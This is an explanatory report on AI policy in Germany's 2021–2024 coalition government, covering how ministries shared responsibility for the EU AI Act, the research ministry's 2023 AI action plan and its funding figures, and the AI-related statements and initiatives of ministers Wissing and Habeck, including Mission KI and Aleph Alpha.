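# AI policy in Germany's traffic-light coalition, 2021–2024: Stark-Watzinger, Wissing and Habeck

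## Which ministries and parties decided German AI policy

Chancellor Olaf Scholz's Social Democrats (SPD) governed Germany from December 2021 to November 2024 with the Greens and the smallest partner, the market-liberal Free Democrats (FDP). The press called them the traffic-light coalition after their party colours of red, green and yellow. It was the first three-party federal government since 1957, according to *Merz’ European Policy-making* (Süß, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri.

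The new ministers inherited a funded national AI strategy from Angela Merkel's government. They also had to decide what Germany wanted from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. No ministry had sole responsibility for either the strategy or Germany's position on the Act.

| Ministry | Minister | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
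| Economy (BMWK) | Robert Habeck, Greens | Joint lead on the AI Act and on the AI strategy |
| Justice (BMJ) | Marco Buschmann, FDP | Joint lead on the AI Act |
| Digital (BMDV) | Volker Wissing, FDP | Spoke for Germany on the AI Act in the EU's telecommunications Council |
| Research (BMBF) | Bettina Stark-Watzinger, FDP | Joint lead on the AI strategy; research funding |
| Labour (BMAS) | Hubertus Heil, SPD | Joint lead on the AI strategy |

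So each coalition party had one lead ministry for the strategy, but no SPD ministry led on the AI Act. The SPD's ministries could comment on the act, as every ministry could, and the party also held the chancellorship.

### The strategy of 2018 and 2020

Merkel's last government, a coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats, published Germany's AI strategy in November 2018. On 2 December 2020 the cabinet adopted an update that raised planned funding until 2025 from 3 to 5 billion euros.

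The money arrived more slowly than the announcement suggested. In March 2024 the federal government gave the figures in reply to a written parliamentary question from the CDU/CSU, by then in opposition (Bundesregierung, 2024). The budgets for 2019, 2020 and 2021 had each supplied 500 million euros and the 2020 stimulus package another 2 billion, a total of 3.5 billion that came entirely from decisions by Merkel's government. The ministries had spent about 1.97 billion of this and committed a further 1.04 billion. The other 1.5 billion of the promised 5 billion had not reached any budget, with less than two years to go.

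The research, economy and labour ministries were supposed to develop the strategy further. The same reply lists their talks with the other ministries: five meetings of state secretaries (the senior officials directly below a minister), two cabinet retreats, a meeting of department heads in April 2023 and five workshops that July. When the CDU/CSU asked for a timetable, the government referred it to an earlier answer. Stark-Watzinger's ministry had meanwhile gone ahead with its own AI action plan in November 2023.

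### The decree of 8 December 2021

German chancellors divide work among the ministries by organisational decree, and Scholz issued his on the day he took office. It renamed the transport ministry the Ministry for Digital and Transport and gave it telecommunications and national, European and international digital policy, most of which had belonged to the economy ministry. Responsibility for computer games moved from the transport ministry to the economy ministry. In a March 2022 reply to the CDU/CSU, the Bundesregierung (2022) counted 38 officials who moved to Wissing's ministry and four who moved to Habeck's. The CDU/CSU had also asked why the government had not put all digital matters into one ministry, and the government answered that digitalisation concerned every ministry.

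Despite those transfers, Wissing did not get the lead on the AI Act. The Bundesregierung (2022) explained in another reply, in September, that under the decree the economy and justice ministries jointly led on it in the EU's bodies until the negotiations ended. The ministry with the lead on a file (*Federführung*) drafts the position and gathers the other ministries' consent. Wissing's digital ministry presented the position, once the government had agreed it, in the Council of telecommunications ministers, where it regularly represented Germany.

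Responsibility for other EU digital laws was divided differently. The digital ministry led alone on the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. For the Data Act, which covers access to data, a federal government paper of August 2022 on digital responsibilities listed the economy and digital ministries jointly. The same paper described AI as a cross-cutting technology, which left each ministry in charge of AI within its own field. It also set up a coordination group of state secretaries under the head of the Chancellery.

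Stark-Watzinger's ministry had a large research budget and could decide a good deal by choosing what to fund. On the AI Act, though, it was just one of the "further ministries" that took part in the coordination. After the negotiations, the economy and justice ministries still shared the lead on putting the law into practice in Germany, according to the Bundesregierung's September 2024 reply, *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland*.

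### What the parties had agreed on AI

The coalition agreement, the *Koalitionsvertrag 2021–2025* (2021), deals with AI in a few sentences of its chapter on digital policy. The partners promised to strengthen investment "measurably" in AI, quantum technology, cybersecurity, robotics and other fields, but named no sum. They supported the European AI Act and wanted a "multi-level, risk-based approach", protection of digital civil rights and rules on liability, without "ex-ante regulation that inhibits innovation". They also wanted European law to exclude "biometric recognition in public spaces" and automated scoring of people by the state.

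The coalition agreement endorsed the Commission's draft AI law but warned against ex-ante regulation that inhibits innovation. The draft banned some uses of AI outright. High-risk systems, those that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, could enter the market only if they met set requirements and had first gone through a conformity assessment. Low-risk systems carried at most transparency duties. Requiring an assessment before a product goes on sale is ex-ante regulation, so the draft relied on the kind of rule the agreement warned against. The two positions are compatible if the warning applies only to rules that do inhibit innovation, but a Green economy minister and an FDP justice minister could disagree about which rules those are and both cite the text.

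It nevertheless remained the official standard. When the CDU/CSU asked the government in 2022 for its benchmarks in the negotiations, the government quoted these sentences.

### The EU procedure and the foundation models

The Commission writes the proposal for a law such as the AI Act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, then each settle a position. The Council's position is called a general approach. The cover note to the Rat der EU's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2022), the Council's text of 6 December 2022, describes it as a provisional position and the basis for preparing the negotiations with Parliament. The Council and Parliament then negotiate the final text, with the Commission taking part, in what is called the trilogue. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, approves the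 outcome before the ministers do, and Parliament votes on it as well. Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, the trilogue followed, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Between the Council's text and Parliament's, the debate shifted to foundation models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a week before the telecommunications ministers met. Such a chatbot runs on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can use to build many different applications. The final law calls it a "general-purpose AI model". These models fit awkwardly into a law that sorts AI by the risk of each use, because their developers do not know all the ways others will use them.

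The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's Bundestag motion *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) reports that the Council had largely left generative AI out of its text and wanted the Commission to carry out an impact assessment and a consultation first, while Parliament wrote duties for foundation models directly into the law. The governments therefore entered the trilogue without a detailed common position on what became its most contested subject, and the German government had to work out its own during the talks.

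### How Berlin arrives at a position

Article 65 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lets the chancellor set the main lines of policy, makes each minister responsible for running their own ministry, and leaves disputes between ministers to the cabinet as a whole. Süß argues that, of these three rules, the autonomy of the ministries matters most in practice, and that it matters more in Germany than in other EU states. Each ministry is also backed by a party that has its own voters in mind.

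For an EU law, the lead ministry drafts an instruction for Germany's diplomats in Brussels. A coordinating ministry clears the draft with the other ministries and sends it to the diplomats, who negotiate from it. The economy ministry coordinates internal-market matters, so on the AI Act Habeck's officials both co-wrote the German position and cleared and sent the instructions.

If the ministries cannot agree on a position, coalition agreements usually require the German minister in the Council to abstain, the political scientist Andreas Wimmel writes in his 2024 article *„The German Vote“ im Rat der Europäischen Union*. This is known in Brussels as the "German vote".

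When the Council votes by qualified majority, as it does on most laws, an abstention has the effect of a no. A qualified majority requires 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany had 18.72 per cent of the population in March 2024. If it abstains, a law can pass only if the other states that abstain or vote against represent no more than 16.28 per cent. Germany cannot block a law alone, because a blocking minority needs at least four states, but it comes close with one or two other large countries.

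Wissing himself, as transport minister, was behind the best-known example. In autumn 2022 the EU institutions had agreed to end the sale of new cars with combustion engines from 2035, and the ministers' vote in March 2023 looked like a formality. The FDP then demanded a guarantee for cars that run on synthetic fuels, while its coalition partners supported the law as it stood. Italy and Poland opposed the law, so there was no majority without Germany, and the Swedish presidency of the Council took the vote off the agenda. Germany voted yes only after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen intervened with a compromise.

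By contrast, Germany abstained on the supply chain directive after the FDP refused its consent in early 2024. The directive obliges large companies to monitor human rights and environmental protection among their suppliers. The other governments passed it anyway after changes to the text won Italy's support. Table.Media's *German Vote* (2024) also lists the platform work directive and the forced labour regulation among the laws on which the coalition abstained because it had no common position. A party that held out in Berlin could win concessions or end up with a law that Germany had done little to shape, and the outcome depended largely on other governments.

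Wimmel counted 28 German noes and 35 abstentions in the 1,358 qualified-majority votes held from 2010 to 2023. Germany agreed in 95.4 per cent of cases and France in 99.8 per cent, and only four of the 28 countries in the count agreed less often than Germany. None of the German refusals concerned telecommunications. The figures are a weak guide to the traffic-light coalition, which was in office for only the last two of those fourteen years. They also don't capture cases like the combustion engine, where Germany did damage by delaying but voted yes in the end.

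The chancellor can overrule his ministers, but Scholz seldom did so on European questions. Süß cites an exception from September 2023, when the Greens opposed part of the EU's asylum reform and Scholz decided, late in the negotiations, that Germany would support it.

### A shared lead on the AI Act

Habeck's Green-led economy ministry and Buschmann's FDP-led justice ministry shared responsibility for the German position on the AI Act, and neither could settle it without the other. Wissing could present in the Council only what the ministries had agreed, though his own ministry also took part in the coordination and could object there. The FDP held two of the three posts but could not decide the position alone, because a Green refusal was enough to leave Germany without one.

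The federal government's reply to the CDU/CSU in September 2022 was an early sign of how slowly the ministries coordinated. Merkel's government had left the first German comments on the draft AI Act to its successor because of the 2021 election. On 20 July 2022 the Czech presidency of the Council asked the member states for written comments. Six weeks later the government gave a single answer to fourteen of the CDU/CSU's questions, including how to define AI, which systems should count as high-risk and what Germany wanted on biometric recognition. It said that the ministries were still coordinating and that it would not anticipate the result. The reply shows that nine months after taking office the coalition had no position on the core of the law that it was ready to state. It does not prove that there was a dispute, since governments often withhold their positions during negotiations.

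In a motion of July 2023, the opposition CDU/CSU-Fraktion said that Wissing had failed to exert influence in the Council because of discord among all three coalition parties, and cited the double lead as a symptom. The motion is partisan and overstates Wissing's role. It cites the government's reply to claim that the digital ministry conducted the actual negotiations in Brussels, but the reply assigns him only the ministers' Council and leaves the lead in the EU's bodies to the other two ministries. The motion's firmer evidence is that Germany approved the general approach of December 2022 only with a written statement reserving further changes. A year later, when foundation models were under negotiation, the same ministries had to agree again, and the government did not approve the finished law until February 2024.

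### The end of the coalition

On 6 November 2024 Scholz dismissed his finance minister, the FDP leader Christian Lindner, after months of argument over the budget and economic policy, and the FDP left the government. Stark-Watzinger and Buschmann gave up their posts. Cem Özdemir, the Green agriculture minister, took on the research ministry as well. Wissing left the FDP and stayed in the cabinet, keeping the digital ministry and taking over justice. Habeck remained economy minister. For the last six months, Wissing and Habeck held the three posts that mattered for the AI Act, in a minority government of SPD and Greens that needed opposition votes to pass any law.

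The government had planned to bring the German law implementing the AI Act to cabinet in the first quarter of 2025, but the task passed to the next coalition, of CDU/CSU and SPD. On 6 May 2025 the new chancellor, Friedrich Merz, created a separate Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation by decree (*Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). In March 2026 its minister, Karsten Wildberger, spoke to the Bundestag about implementing the AI Act (*Rede zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*).

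## The research ministry's AI action plan of 2023

Bettina Stark-Watzinger launched her AI action plan on 23 August 2023 with a short summary. Her ministry, the BMBF, published the full text, *Aktionsplan Künstliche Intelligenz*, on 7 November. The CDU/CSU asked why she had presented a summary of an unpublished plan. The government answered that the ministry had wanted to discuss its ideas with interested parties early. Its full reply, the Bundesregierung's *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023), covers more than fifty questions and is the most useful source on the plan's funding. On 29 November the Bundestag's research committee questioned Mario Brandenburg, a parliamentary state secretary (a member of parliament who assists a minister), about the plan.

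The plan updates the research ministry's part of the 2018 national AI strategy. Stark-Watzinger writes in the foreword that the plan is not a new strategy. She could hardly have promised more, because she could commit only her own ministry's budget. She invited the other ministries to add their own measures.

### Eleven fields of action

The plan has eleven fields of action in three groups. The first group, on infrastructure, covers the research base, new research topics, computing power and skills. The second covers the use of AI in business, health, science and education, and the third covers European cooperation, public debate and regulation. For each field, the ministry describes where Germany stands, what it wants to achieve and what it will contribute. The ministry counts 50 measures already running and promises at least 20 more.

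The ministry considered German AI research strong but its commercial use weak. Germany regularly ranked among the top five or six countries for AI publications and citations, but only 15 per cent of German companies used AI. Private investors put 2.35 billion dollars into AI in Germany in 2022, about half the British figure and a twentieth of the American one. The ministry therefore wanted more spin-off companies, more help for small firms and easier access to computers and data.

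The funding of the six AI competence centres, at 61 million euros a year, is one of the few measures with a stated budget. Five of the centres are at universities, and the sixth is the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The largest machine in the plan is JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre that was due to start in the last quarter of 2024. It was to be Europe's first exascale computer, able to perform a billion billion calculations per second. New machines in Munich and Stuttgart would follow in 2026 and 2027. All three belonged to a programme that had been running since 2017 and, according to the federal government, needed no new funding decision in 2024.

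In September 2023 the ministry invited applications for research groups led by women and for projects on "flexible, resilient and efficient" machine-learning models. By November it had not set a budget or starting date for two other new measures, a research network on AI inspired by neurobiology and a programme to train researchers in digital health.

Some of the goals are specific enough to check:

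- Germany should lead Europe in AI publications, ahead of Britain.
- It should double its AI patents and draw level with Japan and South Korea.
- AI researchers should become one of the ten largest user groups on the supercomputers.
- Women should make up at least half of the young AI researchers whom the ministry supports on the way to a professorship.

None of these goals has a deadline, and the patent goal lacks a base year. Many of the others only give a direction, such as a "substantial" increase in companies' use of AI.

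### How the ministry counted 1.6 billion euros

Stark-Watzinger announced that her ministry alone would invest more than 1.6 billion euros in AI during the electoral term. The plan contains one table of yearly budgets:

| Year | AI budget of the research ministry (million euros) | Status in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 17.4 | Spent |
| 2018 | 20.5 | Spent |
| 2019 | 41.9 | Spent |
| 2020 | 85.7 | Spent |
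| 2021 | 120.2 | Spent |
| 2022 | 280.4 | Spent |
| 2023 | 427.2 | Planned |
| 2024 | 483.3 | Planned |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 1.19 billion euros, about 400 million less than the 1.6 billion announced. When the CDU/CSU asked about the gap, the federal government replied that the 1.6 billion combined money already paid out during the term, money committed to current AI measures and authorisations in the draft budget for 2024. Some of those were commitment authorisations, which let a ministry promise grants now and pay them in later years.

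The 1.6 billion could include payments due after 2024, the last year in the table. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not necessarily a mistake. But the government did not break down the 1.6 billion, could not yet give details for 2025 and made the whole sum subject to the availability of funds. When Stark-Watzinger announced the sum, parliament had not yet passed the 2024 budget.

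The government conceded that the figures for 2022 and for the years from 2023 were only partly comparable, because the ministry had changed what it counted. Up to 2022 the ministry had reported only its share of the 3.5 billion euros in additional money for the national strategy. For the action plan it also counted projects paid for from other funds, if they had a clear connection to AI.

The ministry's AI budget clearly grew a lot after 2017, but an unknown part of the jump in 2023 came from counting more projects. This weakens the plan's claim that the budget had grown more than twentyfold since 2017. The 2022 figure is 16 times that of 2017, and the 2023 figure is almost 25 times.

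Of the 483.3 million euros planned for 2024, 232.8 million, or nearly half, came from the previous government's stimulus package of 2020. The CDU/CSU asked how much each line of the ministry's budget contained for new AI grants in 2024. The government named about 10 million euros for information technology and software, 2.9 million for digital health and data science, and 2.4 million for communication systems and IT security. It planned no new grants under most of the other lines. These sums understate the new activity somewhat, since a research project often costs little in its first year. Even so, most of the money was evidently for institutions and projects that the ministry already supported.

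Some press reports made the increase look larger than it was. The Next Web's *Germany doubles funds for AI ‘made in Europe’* (2023) reported that German funding would rise to nearly 1 billion euros, matching the billion that the EU spends on AI research each year. The figures in the ministry's table come close to a billion only if one adds 2023 and 2024 together. The ministry's planned budget for 2024 was about half the EU's annual amount.

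### The 150 professorships

The plan's best-known promise, of new AI professorships and skills centres, was a misunderstanding. Science|Business' *Germany promises huge boost in artificial intelligence research funding and European coordination* (2023) reported that Germany would get 150 new AI professorships and six new skills centres, while The Next Web wrote of 150 new university labs. Universities and research institutes had already created the professorships with the ministry's support since the 2018 strategy, as the federal government told parliament in November. The six centres were evidently the existing competence centres.

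The ministry was partly to blame for the error. According to the CDU/CSU's question, the August summary listed the "150 additional" professorships under the heading "Neuerungen" (new features). The November text is clearer because it refers to the additional professorships "so far". Brandenburg nevertheless told the committee that the plan went beyond the strategy in places, citing the increase in professorships from the 100 originally announced to 150.

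A Humboldt professorship, meant to attract leading researchers to Germany, cost the ministry about 710,000 euros a year, while a post in the tenure-track programme for younger academics cost about 120,000. According to a critical paper printed by the Bundestag, the government had planned up to 30 Humboldt professorships in AI by 2024 and had not yet awarded them all.

### Stark-Watzinger's view of risk

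In her foreword, Stark-Watzinger complains that extreme views of AI, as a cure-all or a risk to humanity, get the most attention. She calls AI a key technology, "perhaps the central one of the 21st century", and writes that mere regulation or bans will not help Germany use it well. The BMBF goes further in the introduction, arguing that the debate about risk needs a scientific and empirical basis and that "extreme or doomsday scenarios" must not guide policy.

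The ministry knew of the warnings it was rejecting. As evidence of growing concern, it cites the May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. For the demand for a moratorium, it cites the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. For the demand for a complete ban on developing advanced AI, it cites an article in *Time* by the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

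The plan places these demands at one end of a range that starts with voluntary self-regulation by companies. It does not discuss the arguments for them. It argues on competitive grounds that a country that concentrates on risks and bans, or mainly tries to slow AI down, will miss the benefits and lose its influence over the technology. This is a reason for Germany not to stop alone, but a weaker reply to the open letter, which called for every laboratory to pause at the same time.

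The ministry did take more immediate risks seriously. The action plan mentions false answers and bias in large models, their energy use, fake scientific papers, political manipulation and the growing dominance of a few companies in research. The ministry offered research funding to address some of these. It planned a programme on secure AI, a test environment for generative AI in IT security, and more work on robustness and on explainability, the ability to see why a system reached a result. Brandenburg told the committee that a considerable part of the ministry's funding went into explainable AI.

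The security research started small, with 2.4 million euros planned for 2024 from the budget line for communication systems and IT security, which had not funded any AI projects before. It addressed cyberattacks and unreliable results, but none of the listed measures dealt specifically with the loss of human control over AI that worried Yudkowsky.

### Regulating use and exempting research

The ministry supported the AI Act's risk-based approach. It expected that people in Germany would accept AI only if the law kept harmful effects under control. It also warned that a requirement developers cannot technically meet amounts to a ban, and that Germany could fall behind "more carefree" countries. It therefore wanted to regulate the use of AI but not research on it. The ministry backed the European Parliament's position that the law should not cover AI used for scientific research, and it wanted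 scientists to help write the technical standards.

At the launch in August, Stark-Watzinger presented European caution as a competitive advantage. "We have AI that is explainable, trustworthy and transparent," she said. The KI Bundesverband, the German association of AI companies, told Science|Business that it was an open question whether the AI Act would work in practice as quality control, and it feared higher development costs and legal uncertainty.

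Petra Sitte of the Left party argued in the committee that if the law exempted research, companies could avoid it by developing their systems in joint projects with universities. She also asked how other researchers could check results from AI they could not understand. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023), Brandenburg answered the question about checking results by describing research on explainability. On the law, he said that the ministry would first wait for the final text. He did not explain how to keep companies from using an exemption as a loophole.

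He was more definite about foundation models. He said the ministry "fully" shared the position that Germany had just taken with France and Italy, and that regulating the models themselves made no sense. He also opposed using a model's size to decide which rules apply, pointing out that a megabyte was once a lot of data and that legislation is slow. But he described the ministry's role in these talks as advising, not negotiating.

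Stark-Watzinger maintained her position in January 2024, when she opened a European AI workshop in Brussels. According to the FDP's *EU in die KI-Spitzenposition bringen* (2024), she noted that the World Economic Forum ranked AI second on its list of risks, behind extreme weather, and also called AI a "huge, historic opportunity".

### Criticism and the ministry's replies

Thomas Jarzombek, speaking for the CDU/CSU in the committee, called the plan "hot air" and a simulation of government work. He quoted a headline from the news service Research.Table that described it as a list of old projects. He had heard of only one new item, a funding line for generative AI, which Brandenburg had presented at the start of the session as a way to close a gap left by older programmes. Brandenburg did not address the charge that the projects were old in his later answers. The budget answers largely support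 Jarzombek on funding, although he overlooked the research groups led by women.

The coalition parties defended the plan. Anna Christmann of the Greens applied the phrase "hot air" to the previous government instead, which had promised 5 billion euros for AI and spent about 1 billion. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Die deutsche Antwort auf ChatGPT* (2023) praised the plan for presenting a realistic picture of opportunities and risks and for backing its goals with concrete measures.

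The KI Bundesverband (2023) welcomed the plan but found that it lacked concrete measures. It wanted to know how the ministry would divide the 1.6 billion euros, and suspected that the total included projects only loosely connected to AI. In its answer to parliament, printed a few days later, the government listed projects for many budget lines. It also acknowledged that AI projects could not be clearly separated from others, so the suspicion was reasonable, although the list does not prove it.

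The association also complained about computing power. The ministry wanted to expand existing supercomputing centres, while the companies wanted large data centres built for AI. Holger Hoos, an AI professor in Aachen, told Science|Business that merely expanding the existing centres would be a "big mistake". Brandenburg argued that Germany had capacity but distributed it badly. The ministry would open its computers to start-ups for early tests, as far as EU state-aid law allowed, but this would not provide the dedicated centres the companies wanted.

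Bitkom (2023), the digital industry association, saw the greatest weakness in the step from research to business. In its survey of 605 companies, 24 per cent placed Germany in the world's leading group in AI research, but only 2 per cent saw it as the leading AI nation. Bitkom blamed strict data rules in particular. Brandenburg promised key points for a research data law in early 2024. Such a law would help scientists more directly than companies.

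Both associations also asked how the plan fitted into a government-wide strategy. In August the KI Bundesverband had pointed to AI cuts across the ministries in the draft 2024 budget in its *KIBV Statement KI Aktionsplan BMBF* (2023). Asked about cuts elsewhere, Brandenburg said he could not comment on other ministries' budgets. In March 2024 the CDU/CSU asked whether the economy, labour and digital ministries would publish their own action plans. The federal government announced none and referred to joint work on the strategy and a review it had commissioned from the OECD.

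### Results by 2026

The ministry carried out some measures quickly, opening two of the new funding lines before the full plan appeared and holding the promised Brussels workshop in January 2024. Chancellor Friedrich Merz did not inaugurate JUPITER until September 2025, more than eight months after the planned start.

Spending on AI in higher education, one of the ongoing measures, fell behind the 33 million euros a year that the federal and state governments had set aside. According to figures published by the Bundestag, spending was 37.3 million euros in 2022, which included needs postponed from 2021, but only 24.2 million in 2023 and 10.7 million in 2024 by mid-August.

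The OECD review put Germany's public AI funding at about 6 euros per person a year, compared with 6.50 in Britain and up to 7.50 in the United States. Those figures cover the national strategy as a whole, so they are of little use for assessing the action plan itself.

*AI Action Plan* (2026), an entry that Germany's national contact point added to the OECD's policy database, still listed the plan as active in June 2026. The entry repeats the figure of 1.6 billion euros and marks the plan as not evaluated. Without an evaluation, a deadline or a base year for patents, the ministry's goals of overtaking Britain in publications and doubling patents cannot count as met.

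## What Volker Wissing and Robert Habeck said and did about AI

Stark-Watzinger decided which research to fund, but Volker Wissing and Robert Habeck had more say over the rules for AI and represented Germany in discussions of them abroad. Wissing's ministry handled AI in the G7, and Habeck was also vice-chancellor. Several of their clearest statements date from November 2023, when the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Heidelberg developer Aleph Alpha announced a large funding round, and the AI Act talks centred on foundation models.

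### Wissing on regulating applications

Wissing welcomed the joint paper on foundation models that Germany, France and Italy had just agreed on. He told Reuters that if Germany wanted to compete at the top, "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023).

The argument is that a company can use the same language model to draft letters or to rank job applicants, and a biased ranking does far more harm than a clumsy letter. Regulating the ranking software deals with that harm without affecting the letters, while regulating the model imposes costs on its developer whatever the use. In January 2024 the federal government put this in legal terms, calling the AI Act product regulation that should apply where risks actually arise.

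The argument works less well for dangers that come from the model itself. A firm that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model can hardly find out whether that model also helps with cyberattacks, let alone remove that ability. The Bletchley Declaration, which Germany supported in November 2023, assigned special responsibility to developers of powerful AI.

Wissing's other theme was overregulation. At the summit on 1 November he warned against a "competition for the strictest regulation", which he expected to cause massive economic disadvantages. On 24 November he called for openness to innovation instead of bans on technologies, and for standards compatible with those of other countries. He set out his views most fully in *AI is the Key to European Competitiveness*, after the October 2024 Digital Summit, when the AI Act was already in force. He praised the law as proof that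 European legislators were shaping technology, but wanted the authorities to apply it proportionately. He cited an estimate by the German Economic Institute that AI could add 330 billion euros to the German economy in ten years. He also wrote that overregulation "drives innovation abroad", but he named no rule that had driven a company away and did not estimate what the AI Act would cost.

Wissing's preferred remedy was the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test new systems before selling them. Companies learn early what the law requires, and the authority sees how the systems behave. Wissing valued the freedom sandboxes give developers. The coalition partners did not disagree about sandboxes, since Habeck's ministry said the government had argued for them throughout the negotiations.

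On risk, Wissing wrote mostly about misuse and dependence. He wrote that AI must not be used to damage democracies, manipulate people or support terrorism. He gave more space to the danger that foreign systems could send business secrets and personal data to countries where governments or competitors might analyse them. He therefore argued that Germany should use only systems from countries that share its values, especially in critical sectors, and should avoid depending on large foreign companies, even those from friendly states. Much of this argument is also about competitiveness. The article does not mention a loss of human control over AI.

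### The G7 code of conduct

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 discussed AI in what it called the Hiroshima process. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, it published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, including generative ones. By late 2024, according to Wissing, more than 50 states and regions had endorsed the code, and the G7 was working with the OECD to get developers to follow it.

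The code applies to developers, regardless of how others later use their systems. Wissing was evidently willing to ask developers to follow rules as long as the rules were not legally binding. Seven governments with different laws could also agree on a voluntary code more easily than on a binding one.

It is hard to say how much of the code was Wissing's work. His parliamentary state secretary, Daniela Kluckert, told the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 November 2023 that Germany had initiated the Hiroshima process. In the same session, the FDP member Maximilian Mordhorst credited Wissing with helping push the code forward. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), neither named a passage that came from Berlin.

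### Mission KI

Wissing also wanted voluntary standards at home. His ministry set up Mission KI, a national initiative for AI and the data economy, with acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, and 32 million euros of federal money. Mission KI (2023) described three aims:

- to connect data spaces, in which organisations share data under common rules, across industries and borders
- to develop quality and testing standards, and on that basis a voluntary German quality seal for AI
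- to bring founders together with investors and make it easier for researchers to start companies

Six organisations were to develop the standards, including the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, the auditing firm PwC and the TÜV AI Lab, which belongs to Germany's technical inspection sector. The initiative also chose Berlin and Kaiserslautern for its first AI centres. The Berlin centre was for members of the public to try out AI and discuss its limits. The Kaiserslautern centre, run with the research centre DFKI, was to help companies test their products.

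By October 2024 Mission KI had produced a minimum standard for AI applications below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. The Act imposes few requirements on such applications, so a supplier would adopt the standard mainly to win customers' trust. According to a reply by the Bundesregierung (2024), Mission KI presented the standard at the Digital Summit in Frankfurt, which the digital and economy ministries hosted together on 21 and 22 October. In July it had held a first matchmaking event in Heilbronn, where start-ups and smaller companies agreed on several joint projects.

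Wissing claimed that the standard guaranteed compliance with European AI rules because it followed the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group. But those guidelines were written before the AI Act, and Mission KI had not yet tested the standard on applications already in use. When the coalition broke up in November, the initiative had a written standard and some business contacts, but not yet a tested quality seal. Wissing did not mention the two centres in his account of the initiative's results.

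### Habeck's argument from sovereignty

At a press conference in early November 2023, Habeck called sovereignty in AI "extremely important" and said Europe would not have won much if it had "the best regulation but no European companies". The Next Web reported the remarks in *How Europe is racing to resolve its AI sovereignty woes* (2023).

The federal government defined technological sovereignty as a state's ability to provide and develop critical technologies itself, or to obtain them without one-sided dependence on other economic areas. Europe was weak in both respects. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU told the digital committee that 73 per cent of large AI models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. Habeck argued that although a law can set conditions for these models, it cannot supply an alternative if their owners raise prices or withdraw them.

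Habeck said less about risk. On his way into the Bletchley summit, he described AI as mainly an opportunity, for example in climate protection, early warning systems and the detection of diseases. He said that AI could be misused, and that the EU therefore wanted to regulate how people use it but not restrict the technology itself. Wissing held the same position. Meta.mk's *Germany's Habeck* took Habeck's comments from the news agency dpa.

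The government's spending only partly matched the argument. In a February 2024 answer to parliament, it said its ministries had together put 1.54 billion euros into AI in 2022 and 2023. It could clearly assign 209 million euros to start-ups and smaller companies and 730 million to research. By then it had committed 53 million euros to these companies for 2024. The answer does not show how much came from Habeck's ministry.

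The government also admitted that companies, especially small ones, had too little computing capacity for large AI models. In January 2023, the KI Bundesverband had proposed a German computing infrastructure for such models in its feasibility study *Large European AI Models*. After examining the proposal, the government found it unsuitable and had no money for it in the budget. It offered companies better access to existing computers instead, so European companies that wanted to train models as large as the American ones would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

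### Habeck's support for Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha seemed the German company most likely to manage this. Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple employee, co-founded it in 2019, and in April 2022 it released Luminous, a model that worked in five European languages. The company sold to businesses and public authorities and promised them AI they could check and run under their own control. Before its big funding round, Andrulis told the Bundestag that the company had raised 28 million euros, a thousandth of OpenAI's capital.

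Habeck stood beside Andrulis at the press conference where he spoke about sovereignty. The occasion was a funding round that Aleph Alpha (2023) put at "more than half a billion US Dollars". The company explained the sum only in July 2024, after the journalist Thomas Knüwer had questioned it. According to The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024), the total was 470 million euros:

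| Part of the package | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Equity (money for shares) | 110 |
| Research funding | 300 |
| Order commitments | 60 |

Less than a quarter was therefore investment in the usual sense. The research money was a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the billionaire behind the supermarket chain Lidl. It went to a research company that a non-profit foundation owns and that licenses its results to Aleph Alpha. The orders were future sales. None of these amounts appears to have come from the federal government, so Habeck's support at the launch was political rather than financial.

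It did bring attention, which also had drawbacks for a company of about 60 people. Bergen (2024), in *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement*, quotes an early investor who was shocked by the praise in the press. People close to the company told Bergen that slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion had held it back. The company had forecast sales of 5.9 million euros for 2023 but made less than 1 million.

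In late summer 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing with the largest models and concentrated on PhariaAI, software that lets companies and authorities work with models from different suppliers. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis said. He lost his post as chief executive in October 2025 and later left the company, while the Schwarz Group, Lidl's parent company, gained influence. According to Aleph Alpha's *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, accumulated losses rose from 31.7 to 65.8 million euros in 2025. In early 2026 the company cut around 50 jobs.

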